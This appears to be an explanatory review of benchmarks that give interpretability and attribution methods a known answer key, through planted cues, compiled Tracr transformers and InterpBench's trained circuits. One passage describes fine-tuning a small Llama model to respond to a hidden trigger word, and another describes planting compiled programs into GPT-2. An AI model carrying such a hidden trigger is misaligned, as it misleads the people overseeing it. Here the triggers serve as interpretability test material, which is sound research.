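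Zhou and colleagues solved the problem by making every feature except the planted cue an unreliable guide to the label. They started with two classes of natural images, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A model that looks only at the original content then cannot have an expected accuracy above max(r, 1 − r), which is 50 per cent when r = 0.5 and the labels are random. Next, they altered each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive. A model that beats the limit must be using that alteration.

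On a small test set, a model might beat the limit by luck, but not by much. A model that guesses on 200 images has less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of getting 190 right.

The answer key must also account for cues that are missing from an image. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network may classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark, so a heatmap that highlights the empty strip is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the alterations could have changed as part of the correct answer.

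The image experiments used 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, with species that a network easily confuses paired together. The researchers planted one of five cues: a watermark, blurring, noise, a change of brightness or a shift in colour. Of 100 networks trained with random labels, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Almost all of the attribution in these 70 networks should fall within the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. When the region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP placed 69 per cent of the attribution there on average, compared with 40 per cent for a random heatmap. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also did better when the watermark was more visible, although people most need explanations for cues they would otherwise overlook.

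Even when the original content remains partly predictive, the Shapley value sets a minimum share of credit for the planted cue. If r = 0.8 and the network is always right, its accuracy rises from 0.5 without any information to 1 with all of it. Learning the cue first adds 0.5, and learning it second adds at least 0.2, because the original content alone gives at most 0.8. The cue's average contribution is therefore at least 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, or 70 per cent. Only some combinations of method and cue met this minimum. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks, but not for the other cues.

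Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text. They gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They tested attention, a part of many language networks that gives each word a weight, often read as its importance. The network classified over 97 per cent of the reviews correctly, so it had to be using the articles. Yet across 11 training runs, the articles received on average only 10.3 per cent of the attention, while making up 7.9 per cent of the words. The share was probably this low because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it assigns the weights, so a high weight on "beer" may partly reflect the "the" in front of it.

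Rationale models, which select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone, did better. In nearly all cases, they selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of the review carried information about the label, the models sometimes selected useless articles from the other half and missed useful ones. The classifier did receive those useless articles, but a reader would wrongly conclude that they mattered.

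*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) reported similar problems with images. In seven simple simulated tasks, existing heatmap methods had significant shortcomings, especially when the model's reasoning was complex. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real model, developers train one that must use a known cue and check whether their method finds it.

### Equations and known distributions

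With tables of numbers, researchers can write down the equation that produces the labels. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) treated such an equation as the correct explanation when they tested LIME in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*. One of their data sets had 54 imaginary loan applications, and both networks they trained on it classified all 54 correctly. As with the copied column, correct labels do not show that a network follows the equation. To put the answer key into LIME's format, they also ran the equation's data through the last steps of LIME. Any distortion from those steps would then affect both the key and the explanation being tested, so the comparison could miss it.

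*A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) is similarly circular. It presents synthetic images with a planted score for every pixel and validates those scores by comparing them with LIME's, so they can't provide an independent test of LIME.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in XAI-Bench, a collection of data sets introduced in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. They choose the distribution of the inputs and compute the answer from the trained model. Many attribution methods try to approximate Shapley values, which require the model's expected output when only some inputs are known. Researchers can only estimate how the hidden inputs vary in real data, but they know how they vary in an artificial distribution. For example, if two inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation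 ρ, and the second has the value x₂, then the first has mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². A program can draw hidden values from this distribution, run the model on each and average the outputs to estimate the expected output.

The team trained a small neural network on inputs with a correlation of 0.5 and scored several methods on five metrics. Two of the metrics gave these results, where higher is better:

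| Method | Correlation with the known Shapley values | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.543 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.562 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.525 |

Monotonicity adds the inputs one at a time in order of their scores and checks whether their effects follow the same order. The breakDown method came first on this metric and last on the other. But the monotonicity values are so close together that the metric hardly separates the methods, and random scores came out ahead of LIME.

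SHAPR's win is unsurprising because its developers designed it to approximate Shapley values for correlated inputs, which is what this column measures. The key uses the conditioning version of the Shapley value, which can give credit to an input the model never uses, though Liu and colleagues also provide the forcing version. Most methods did worse when inputs were correlated. On one measure, LIME's performance fell by up to 90 per cent when the correlation was almost perfect.

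### Setting the weights by hand

A more drastic reply to the objection is to set the network's weights by hand instead of training it. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, argue that this is easier than designing training data that rules out every unwanted shortcut. They built an image classifier from logical operations. A unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and limits the result to between 0 and 1 computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Without the subtraction it computes "or". Multiplying an input by −1 and adding 1 gives "not". Early layers detect patterns of 3 by 3 pixels, later ones combine these into concepts, and the last layers check which concepts are present and where.

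The answer key came from tracing each pixel's influence back from the output. Of 14 attribution methods, integrated gradients matched the key best, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for positive and negative influence. GradCAM scored 0.46 and LIME 0.41. GradCAM, which had done well on BAM, highlighted every copy of a concept, including copies at positions that did not count. It uses the last convolutional layer, and this network discards the irrelevant copies only after that layer. GradCAM's coarse heatmap is also better suited to BAM, which averages over a large object, than to this test, which compares individual pixels.

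One of the classes requires a concept to be absent from four positions, and none of the 14 methods fully showed that absence. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding on missing watermarks. Brandt and colleagues explain that many methods pass no credit through an inactive unit, even when its inactivity causes the output.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to a set of small tests, each for one kind of behaviour. It pairs hand-built networks with artificial tables, and includes ordinary networks trained on the same tables for comparison. Every method had an error close to zero when the network computed a simple weighted sum, but the methods differed on harder cases. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input always gives an input of zero no credit, even when zero is meaningful, as it is for a heart rate. The average error of that method in this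 case was 11.9, while integrated gradients and SHAP had no error.

In another test, some inputs cancel the effect of others, much as a normal temperature means little if a patient has just taken fever medicine. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network cancels an input in one place, where the gradient drops to zero, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. This can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients gives the same attributions for any two networks that always produce identical outputs. The trained networks must have computed a somewhat different function, and they did make errors. Building a network by hand guarantees that the correct answer is known, but a method's score may then depend on how sharply the builder wrote the rule.

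The hand-built networks also exposed a software bug. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a test in which some inputs could not affect the result. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library whose version of DeepLIFT applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. Once they corrected it, the error fell to zero. On the trained networks DeepLIFT's error had been 0.002, so a test on those alone would have missed the bug.

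For language models, the researchers resorted to training instead of building networks by hand. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a certain trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that responded most reliably, deleting each word in turn earned a perfect score of 1.0 for identifying the trigger, while integrated gradients scored 0.04. In a version that kept more of its other abilities, no method scored above 0.078. Unlike with a hand-built network, it is unclear whether the methods failed there or the model also responded to other words.

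### Taking the answer from the network's own behaviour

Another approach trains the network without constraining which features it learns, then measures which ones it uses. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 images of 50 artificial bird species that differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. A program can remove any of these parts and fill in the background behind it. They measure the importance of a part, such as the wings, by how much the network's output falls when that part is removed. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, the training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is already familiar with incomplete birds.

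Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also extended this design to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables. They had to drop three of the 50 species because these differed from others only in colour. They made each time series by tracing a bird's outline and recording the distance of each point from the centre. The classifier for these series was mediocre, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63, but the test is still valid because the key describes the network whether its predictions are right or wrong.

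They compared the output of nine methods with the answer key on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. On silhouettes, no method scored above 0.38. On time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input, scored highest at 0.52, while a version of SHAP scored 0.007. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for LIME.

The gradient does well on tables largely because of how the answer key is defined. Each input can take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the key records how the output changes when an input drops by one step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients measures the effect of moving an input from zero to its actual value, so it can measure that effect accurately and still disagree with the key.

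Removing whole parts raises a different problem when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Suppose a network computes "or" from two inputs, and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so a key based on single removals gives both a score of zero, although removing both would change the output. Zhou and colleagues had already criticised deletion tests for this reason. The tracing rule of Brandt and colleagues instead divides the credit equally between the two inputs, so the two answer keys disagree even though the network's mechanism is completely known.

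## How can a program be compiled into a transformer whose circuit is known?

The ground truth for image classifiers marks regions of an image, such as a pasted dog or the strip where a watermark could appear, which is enough to check a heatmap. A circuit discovery method returns components, such as an attention head in one layer and an MLP in the next, and the connections between them. Knowing that a network uses the dog isn't enough to check this output, because it doesn't tell us which layer detects the dog.

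Brandt and colleagues built a classifier with a known mechanism, but they had to design each piece by hand, and it was not a transformer. To produce many test models, researchers needed a way to turn any suitable program into transformer weights. This first required describing a transformer's operations as a programming language.

### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with `tokens`, the input sequence, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. For the input "x a x", these are [x, a, x] and [0, 1, 2].

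One of the two main ways to make a new sequence is an elementwise operation, which processes each position separately and corresponds to an MLP layer. For example, testing whether each token equals "x" gives [1, 0, 1].

A program moves information between positions by using `select` and then `aggregate`. `select` compares each position with every other and records which of them meet a condition. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions. Together they correspond to an attention head, whose query-key part selects the positions and whose output-value part passes on the averaged values.

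RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program corresponds closely enough to a transformer that a programmer can work out the transformer's size from the program. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head, in a layer after the ones that compute its inputs. Weiss and colleagues left the calculation of actual weights to others.

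### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that does calculate them. Their main example is a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines:

| Line of the program | Result for "x a x" |
|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
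| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 2/3 |

Tracr first traces the program into a graph of which variables depend on which. Here `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the positions, and `is_x` depends on the tokens. Next, it lists the values each variable might take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. With inputs of up to three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

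The compiler then translates each operation separately, using a library of ready-made parts. Elementwise operations become MLPs, most of which work as lookup tables from input values to output values. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.

The compiler also has to put the parts in order. The head that computes `frac_prevs` has to come after the MLP that computes `is_x`. But a Tracr model always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the compiler adds two layers that do nothing, an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end.

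To connect the parts, Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, and reserves them through every layer. A numerical variable such as `is_x` takes up one dimension, which stores its value. A categorical variable, such as the token, uses a one-hot encoding, which has one dimension for each possible value and puts a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the others. The compiler then combines the parts into ordinary weight matrices. The result is a standard transformer except that it lacks layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations in most language models.

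### Running the compiled model

In Lindner and colleagues' version of the example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the token, its position, a marker for the beginning of the sequence and a constant 1. The other two are for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which both start at 0.

On "x a x", the first attention layer changes nothing. The first MLP reads the dimension for the token "x" and writes 1, 0 and 1 into `is_x` at the three positions. The second attention layer then computes the fractions. Its head gives a score of 100 to each selected position, 0 to each unselected one and 50 to the beginning marker. Softmax turns these scores into weights that are proportional to e raised to the score and add up to 1. At the "a", the first two tokens therefore get almost exactly 1/2 each, and the marker gets about 10⁻²². The marker matters only when a program selects no position,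 since the weights must still add up to 1. The second MLP changes nothing, and the model outputs the contents of `frac_prevs`.

| Position | Token | `is_x`, written by the first MLP | Weights in the second attention layer | `frac_prevs`, written by that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | x | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |

Researchers therefore know the model's circuit, which consists of the first MLP and the second attention layer. The MLP takes the tokens as input, while the attention layer sets its attention weights from the positions and averages the values of `is_x`. A circuit discovery method makes a mistake if it includes the first attention layer or leaves out the connection between the MLP and the second attention layer. Researchers can also use the known circuit to predict the results of experiments. If they ablate `is_x`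 at position 0 by setting it to zero, the output should change from 1, 1/2, 2/3 to 0, 0, 1/3.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest using compiled models to test probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. In the example, a probe for "this token is an x" would succeed even before the first MLP has run, because the input already has a dimension for that token. On a natural model, a researcher might conclude from a probe's success at some layer that the layer computes the property. Here the researcher can check the program to see where the model computes `is_x`, and would find that the probe succeeds before that point.

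Longer programs combine the same kinds of parts. To sort a list of distinct numbers, a compiled model finds each number's place by counting how many numbers are smaller. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the smaller numbers and the beginning marker. If there are w smaller numbers, the marker gets a weight of 1/(1 + w), from which an MLP can recover w. In the list 3, 1, 2, at the 3, the head gives the marker a weight of 1/3, so w is 2 and the 3 belongs at position 2, counting from 0. A second head then moves each number to its place.

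Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, including sorting and checking brackets, although they had to rewrite a few of the programs. RASP can't express everything a language model does. Its programs produce a definite output for each position, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and many of the model's components only raise or lower some of those probabilities.

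### Squeezing the variables together

Reserving separate dimensions for every variable wastes space, and natural models are thought to pack their features much more tightly, in superposition. Lindner and colleagues used their models to study how this packing might work. They took a compiled model with D dimensions in its residual stream and squeezed the stream into a smaller number, d, using a single matrix W. Every component wrote to the smaller stream through W and read from it through the transpose of W. They froze all the other weights and trained only W, to minimise

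loss in the output + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term pushes the compressed model to follow the original steps as well as produce the right answer.

The counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept dimensions of their own. The model dropped the dimensions for the other letters, which don't affect the answer, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. These results agreed with earlier work on superposition in much simpler networks, where unimportant features disappeared and less important ones overlapped. A new observation was that `is_x` and the token "x" shared part of their space, probably because they carry almost the same information. The researchers could interpret W this way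 only because they already knew what each of the original dimensions meant.

The compressed sorting model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each number's place in the sorted list, which the original model stored as a one-hot encoding and the compressed model seemed to store as a single number. They acknowledge that the compiler's labels were then no longer an exact ground truth. The model moved away from the compiled solution even though it had only a few trainable weights and the loss penalised the change.

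### Getting language models to write the programs

A benchmark needs many models, and RASP is awkward to write, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried using language models to write the programs. They chose 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each element of a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. A program counted as correct only if it ran, agreed with an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's own checks, and compiled into a transformer that gave the right answers on the same inputs.

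They set aside 20 of the programs as prompt examples and tested several models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, got 57 right with up to five attempts per task. It passed 96 per cent when it could write in Python, so the tasks themselves were easy for it. It succeeded mostly on short programs, and its score fell to 0.29 out of 1 when the team weighted each task by its number of RASP operations. The team wrote the missing programs by hand and published all 121 with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters.

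Two years later, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of small networks directly, in one reply and without running any code. Its networks for a simplified version of the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. A network of the same shape trained with a standard method had scored 25, though they note that this baseline was probably weak. The written network was in effect a compiled program. Two language models separately translated it back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

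These game networks are not transformers, but *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) extends the approach to transformers for algorithmic and simple language tasks. On the algorithmic tasks, 25 or 26 of every 26 runs produced a transformer that was perfect on hidden test data. Goworek and colleagues expect written networks to make test cases more varied and realistic, but their own results suggest that the approach works less well on tasks that nobody knows how to program, which are often the tasks for which researchers most need help understanding a network. On handwritten digits, which no short program can recognise reliably, Astra's networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy, against 97 per cent for a trained network of the same shape.

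### Later compilers

Tracr's lookup tables grow exponentially with the number of variables, so an operation that depends on ten variables with ten possible values each needs a table with ten billion entries. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by storing only a list of rules that specify which variable to change and under what conditions. Its compiler also allows loops by repeating a single layer, with the same weights, until the program has finished. A short ALTA program can determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s by passing a running answer one position to the right at each repetition.

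This allows larger and more complicated programs, but the compiled weights look no more natural. ALTA still uses one-hot encodings, makes each head either select a position or ignore it, and leaves out layer normalisation. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that its output covers only a small part of the possible weight settings.

Other work puts compiled programs into natural models. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, used Tracr to compile three programs, for adding numbers, counting characters and checking brackets. They then trained the older language model GPT-2-large to do each task, and to form activations from which a linear map could recover those of the compiled model. A third training objective kept its behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. Accuracy on the three tasks was between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Adding noise to the planted directions hurt performance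 much more than adding it to random directions, so the model was using them.

The planted program did not always work on unfamiliar inputs, however. On sequences three times as long as those in training, accuracy was 98.5 per cent for brackets but 2.8 per cent for counting. On four-digit sums, it was 0.9 per cent. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably stops representing the program's variables when the input is very different from its training data. A benchmark built this way would have a reliable answer key only for some inputs.

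*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds circuits, without training, to language models with three to four billion parameters. Current models break several of Tracr's assumptions. The most serious problem is normalisation, which multiplies a token's activations by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so a stored 1 no longer has a predictable size. Sah's circuits therefore store a reference value next to each variable and compute the ratio of the two, which the rescaling doesn't change. On six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication, the two modified models reached 99.17 and 100 per cent accuracy.

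Sah's method was meant to make arithmetic reliable, but it also leaves a fully known circuit inside a naturally trained model, so researchers could test whether a search method finds it. The circuit would not be well hidden, though, because Sah widens the residual stream to give it separate, new dimensions. Its non-zero weights make up less than 0.06 per cent of the total, and there is no ground truth for the computation that the model learned in training.

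### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) lists ways in which Tracr models are unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, each feature has its own directions with no superposition, and the task uses only a small share of the activations. A Tracr model for the "fraction of x" task also had a very different weight distribution from a transformer trained on the same task. Compressing the residual stream doesn't fix this, because a component that was entirely zero stays zero.

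Networks written by language models are similar. In Astra's Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and these have a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. Goworek and colleagues found that training makes nearly all the weights nonzero, with a median size of 0.08 and a maximum below 9. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, studied networks that language models had designed and written for 20 unpublished games. In these networks, 93 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. When Lehmann took the designs of the best-performing language model and trained them from scratch, they solved only 1 per cent of the test episodes, so ordinary training does not readily find these solutions.

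A useless method could get a perfect score on models like these. For example, a program that lists every component with non-zero weights would return the correct circuit for the counting model, the first MLP and the second attention layer, without running the model. In a natural model, the same program would return every component. Internal features have a similar problem. Each variable in a Tracr model lies along the coordinate axes of the residual stream, so a method that treats every axis as a feature will find all the variables. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the axes would prevent this, but the variables would still be at right angles to one another, so the model couldn't test whether a method can separate overlapping features.

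Even a sound method can end up with the wrong settings if it is tuned on compiled models. Many circuit discovery methods ablate a component, measure how much the output changes, and discard the component if the change is below a threshold. In a compiled model, ablating an unused component changes nothing, so any sufficiently small threshold gives the correct circuit. In a natural model, many components have small effects, and the threshold determines which of them the method includes in the circuit. Tuning on compiled models therefore gives a researcher almost no information about where to set the threshold. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers that follow a compiled circuit but have more ordinary weights.

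Thurnherr and Scheurer accept that compiled models are unsuitable for developing methods, but still consider them good for testing. They argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on a compiled model counts against it. Lindner and colleagues likewise call such tests "a minimum bar", but they caution that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have, a possibility that weakens the argument.

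Gradient-based methods could plausibly fail on a compiled model because its attention scores are so extreme. In the compiled sorting model, the head that moves the numbers gives one position a score of 100 and all the others 50 or less, so that position's attention weight is within about 10⁻²¹ of 1. A tiny change in the scores has practically no effect on the output, so a gradient-based method would rate the variable that determines where the head attends as unimportant. Yet replacing that variable with another of its possible values would send a number to the wrong place. A learned head with less extreme scores would give the same method a usable gradient, so the method's failure on the compiled model would be weak evidence of how it performs on natural ones.

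A trained transformer may differ from a compiled one in its algorithm as well as its weights. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written RASP programs, and the attention patterns only sometimes resembled those of the program. For sorting, their program needed two layers, but a transformer with one layer did as well as one with two. It seemed to count how often each symbol occurred, which works when the alphabet is small. However, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small trained transformers, and often recovered simple RASP programs when the transformer could handle inputs longer than those in its training data. Training can therefore produce the kind of algorithm that people write for a compiler, at least on small formal tasks, although the weights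 are very different.

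## Can a transformer be trained to follow a chosen circuit, and do search methods then find it?

The circuits in compiled transformers are known exactly, but the weights are unrealistic. Researchers have also tested circuit discovery on natural models such as GPT-2, which have realistic weights. The circuits in these models are unknown, so the researchers compared their results with circuits that other people had traced by hand. A third option is to train a transformer under constraints that make it follow a circuit chosen in advance.

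### Circuits traced by hand

The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). If a sentence introduces John and Mary and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small continues with "John". In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice, others signal that this name should be avoided, and a last group raises the scores of the remaining names.

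Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this circuit as an answer key, along with two others that people had traced in language models and two from compiled Tracr models. They classified each edge, a connection between two components, as either in the circuit or not. Their search method, ACDC, did well on some of the tasks. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC selected 68 of the model's 32,000 edges for this task, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

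This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ACDC automates the procedure the researchers followed. If that procedure tends to miss part of the circuit, both ACDC's result and the reference circuit will lack that part, and a different method that found it would score lower for including it.

Gupta and colleagues found signs of such gaps in the IOI circuit. They ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences, replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on another sentence, and counted how often the output changed. The output changed 2.8 per cent of the time on average for components in the circuit and 0.9 per cent for those outside it, but some components outside had larger effects than some inside. Replacing the first MLP layer's activation changed the output 99.9 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues did not study that layer, so it isn't in the circuit.

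### How the search methods work

The main search methods compare a clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, where it doesn't. For IOI, the corrupted prompt might replace the second "Mary" with "Bob", so neither earlier name is the obvious answer.

ACDC starts with the whole network and works back from the output. At each edge, it replaces the clean activation with the corrupted one and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the distance grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The method is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every edge it considers. The order in which it considers edges can also affect the result, since each decision depends on which edges it has already removed.

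Subnetwork probing gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few components as possible. The method then rounds each number to 0 or 1. An edgewise version does the same for connections.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing each edge without actually replacing it. As Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain, it can score every edge with one forward and one backward pass through the model. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

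score(u → v) = (aᵤ − aᵤ′) · ∂m/∂aᵥ,

where aᵤ and aᵤ′ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, aᵥ is the input to v, and m measures performance on the task. If the activation differs by 3 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same between the two activations. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values, much as integrated gradients does for the pixels of an image.

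### Training on swapped activations

Gupta and colleagues trained their models with a method based on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces a chosen component's activation with the one it has on another input, the source.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with addition. A program that adds 17 and 25 digit by digit carries a 1 and gets 42. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If we run the program on 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32. A network that follows this program should also output 32 when we make the same swap in whichever component stores the carry.

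Interchange intervention training rewards a network for passing this test. The researchers first choose which part of the network should play the role of each variable in the program. During training, they make the same swap in both and penalise any difference between the outputs:

L_swap = Σ Loss( P[V from s](b), N[π(V) from s](b) ).

Here P is the program, N is the network, b and s are the base and source inputs, V is a variable in the program, and π(V) is the part of the network assigned to V. The square brackets show what the researchers swap, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. A separate loss trains the network to give the correct output when they swap nothing.

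In InterpBench, the program P is a transformer compiled by Tracr, and its variables are its attention heads and MLPs. Each Tracr head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each Tracr MLP corresponds to the MLP in that layer. The new transformer's weights come from gradient descent, but training pushes its heads and MLPs to compute the same things as the corresponding Tracr components.

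### What the swaps miss

The method has a gap, which Gupta and colleagues illustrate with a network that should compute 3x + 2. Suppose that the network has three components and outputs A + B + C. The planted circuit contains only A, which correctly computes 3x + 2. But B computes x and C computes −x, so they cancel out. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, the swaps have these results:

| Swap | A | B | C | Output | Output if only A mattered |
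|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A from source | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B from source | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

The network gives the right answer on every input. It also passes every test in interchange intervention training, which never swaps B or C because the program has no variables that correspond to them. Yet B affects the output, so a search method that correctly included B in the circuit would be marked wrong against the answer key.

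Gupta and colleagues closed the gap with a strictness loss, which swaps components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, N[U from s](b) ),

where y_b is the correct output for the base and U is a component with no counterpart in the program. In the example, swapping B gives 8 instead of 5, so with squared error the penalty is 9. Swapping C gives 2, with the same penalty. To reduce it, gradient descent has to stop B and C from varying with x or make the rest of the network ignore them.

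When Gupta and colleagues trained transformers without this loss, some components outside the intended circuit had large effects. Adding the loss almost eliminated those effects. The original method therefore doesn't guarantee that the intended circuit is a correct answer key, even when the network passes all of the method's tests.

### InterpBench and its realism

InterpBench contains 86 of these semi-synthetic transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based models, whose tasks include removing repeated tokens and reporting what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled models usually had one or two attention heads per layer, but Gupta and colleagues used up to four so that some heads would be outside the circuit. They trained the 16 models until every circuit swap in the validation data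 gave the same output as in the compiled model and no single swap outside the circuit changed the output. Most took one to eight hours to train on one graphics card.

To test whether semi-synthetic transformers resemble natural ones, they compared the weights of three transformers for the "fraction of x" task. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the semi-synthetic transformer's weights were 0.16 away from those of a naturally trained one, while the compiled transformer's were 6.87 away. This shows that the compiled transformer's zeros and extreme values are gone, but it is little evidence about mechanism, because randomly shuffling all the weights in a layer would leave their distribution unchanged.

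A second comparison measured how the models behave during a circuit search. The team ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, ablated the components it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracy of the semi-synthetic models had an average correlation of 0.80 with that of natural models, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. ACDC also tended to find the circuits in compiled models more easily. This comparison is better evidence than the first because it uses the procedure the benchmark is meant to test. Models trained without the strictness loss were slightly closer to natural ones on both comparisons. This might mean that a cleaner answer key makes models somewhat less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion.

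The models are still unusual in that they are tiny, perform only one task each, and have no normalisation layers. They also separate circuit from non-circuit components much more sharply than GPT-2 does. In the IOI model that Gupta and colleagues trained, half of the circuit components changed the output on at least 99 per cent of swaps, while no component outside the circuit did so on more than 0.1 per cent.

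### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues ranked five methods by AUROC, the area under a curve that shows how many true edges a method finds as it includes more false ones. When a method gives every edge a score, AUROC is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

ACDC clearly did better than subnetwork probing (p about 0.0004), but it was not statistically distinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients (p about 0.1). Plain EAP came last. Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison of ACDC and subnetwork probing, on five tasks, was much less conclusive.

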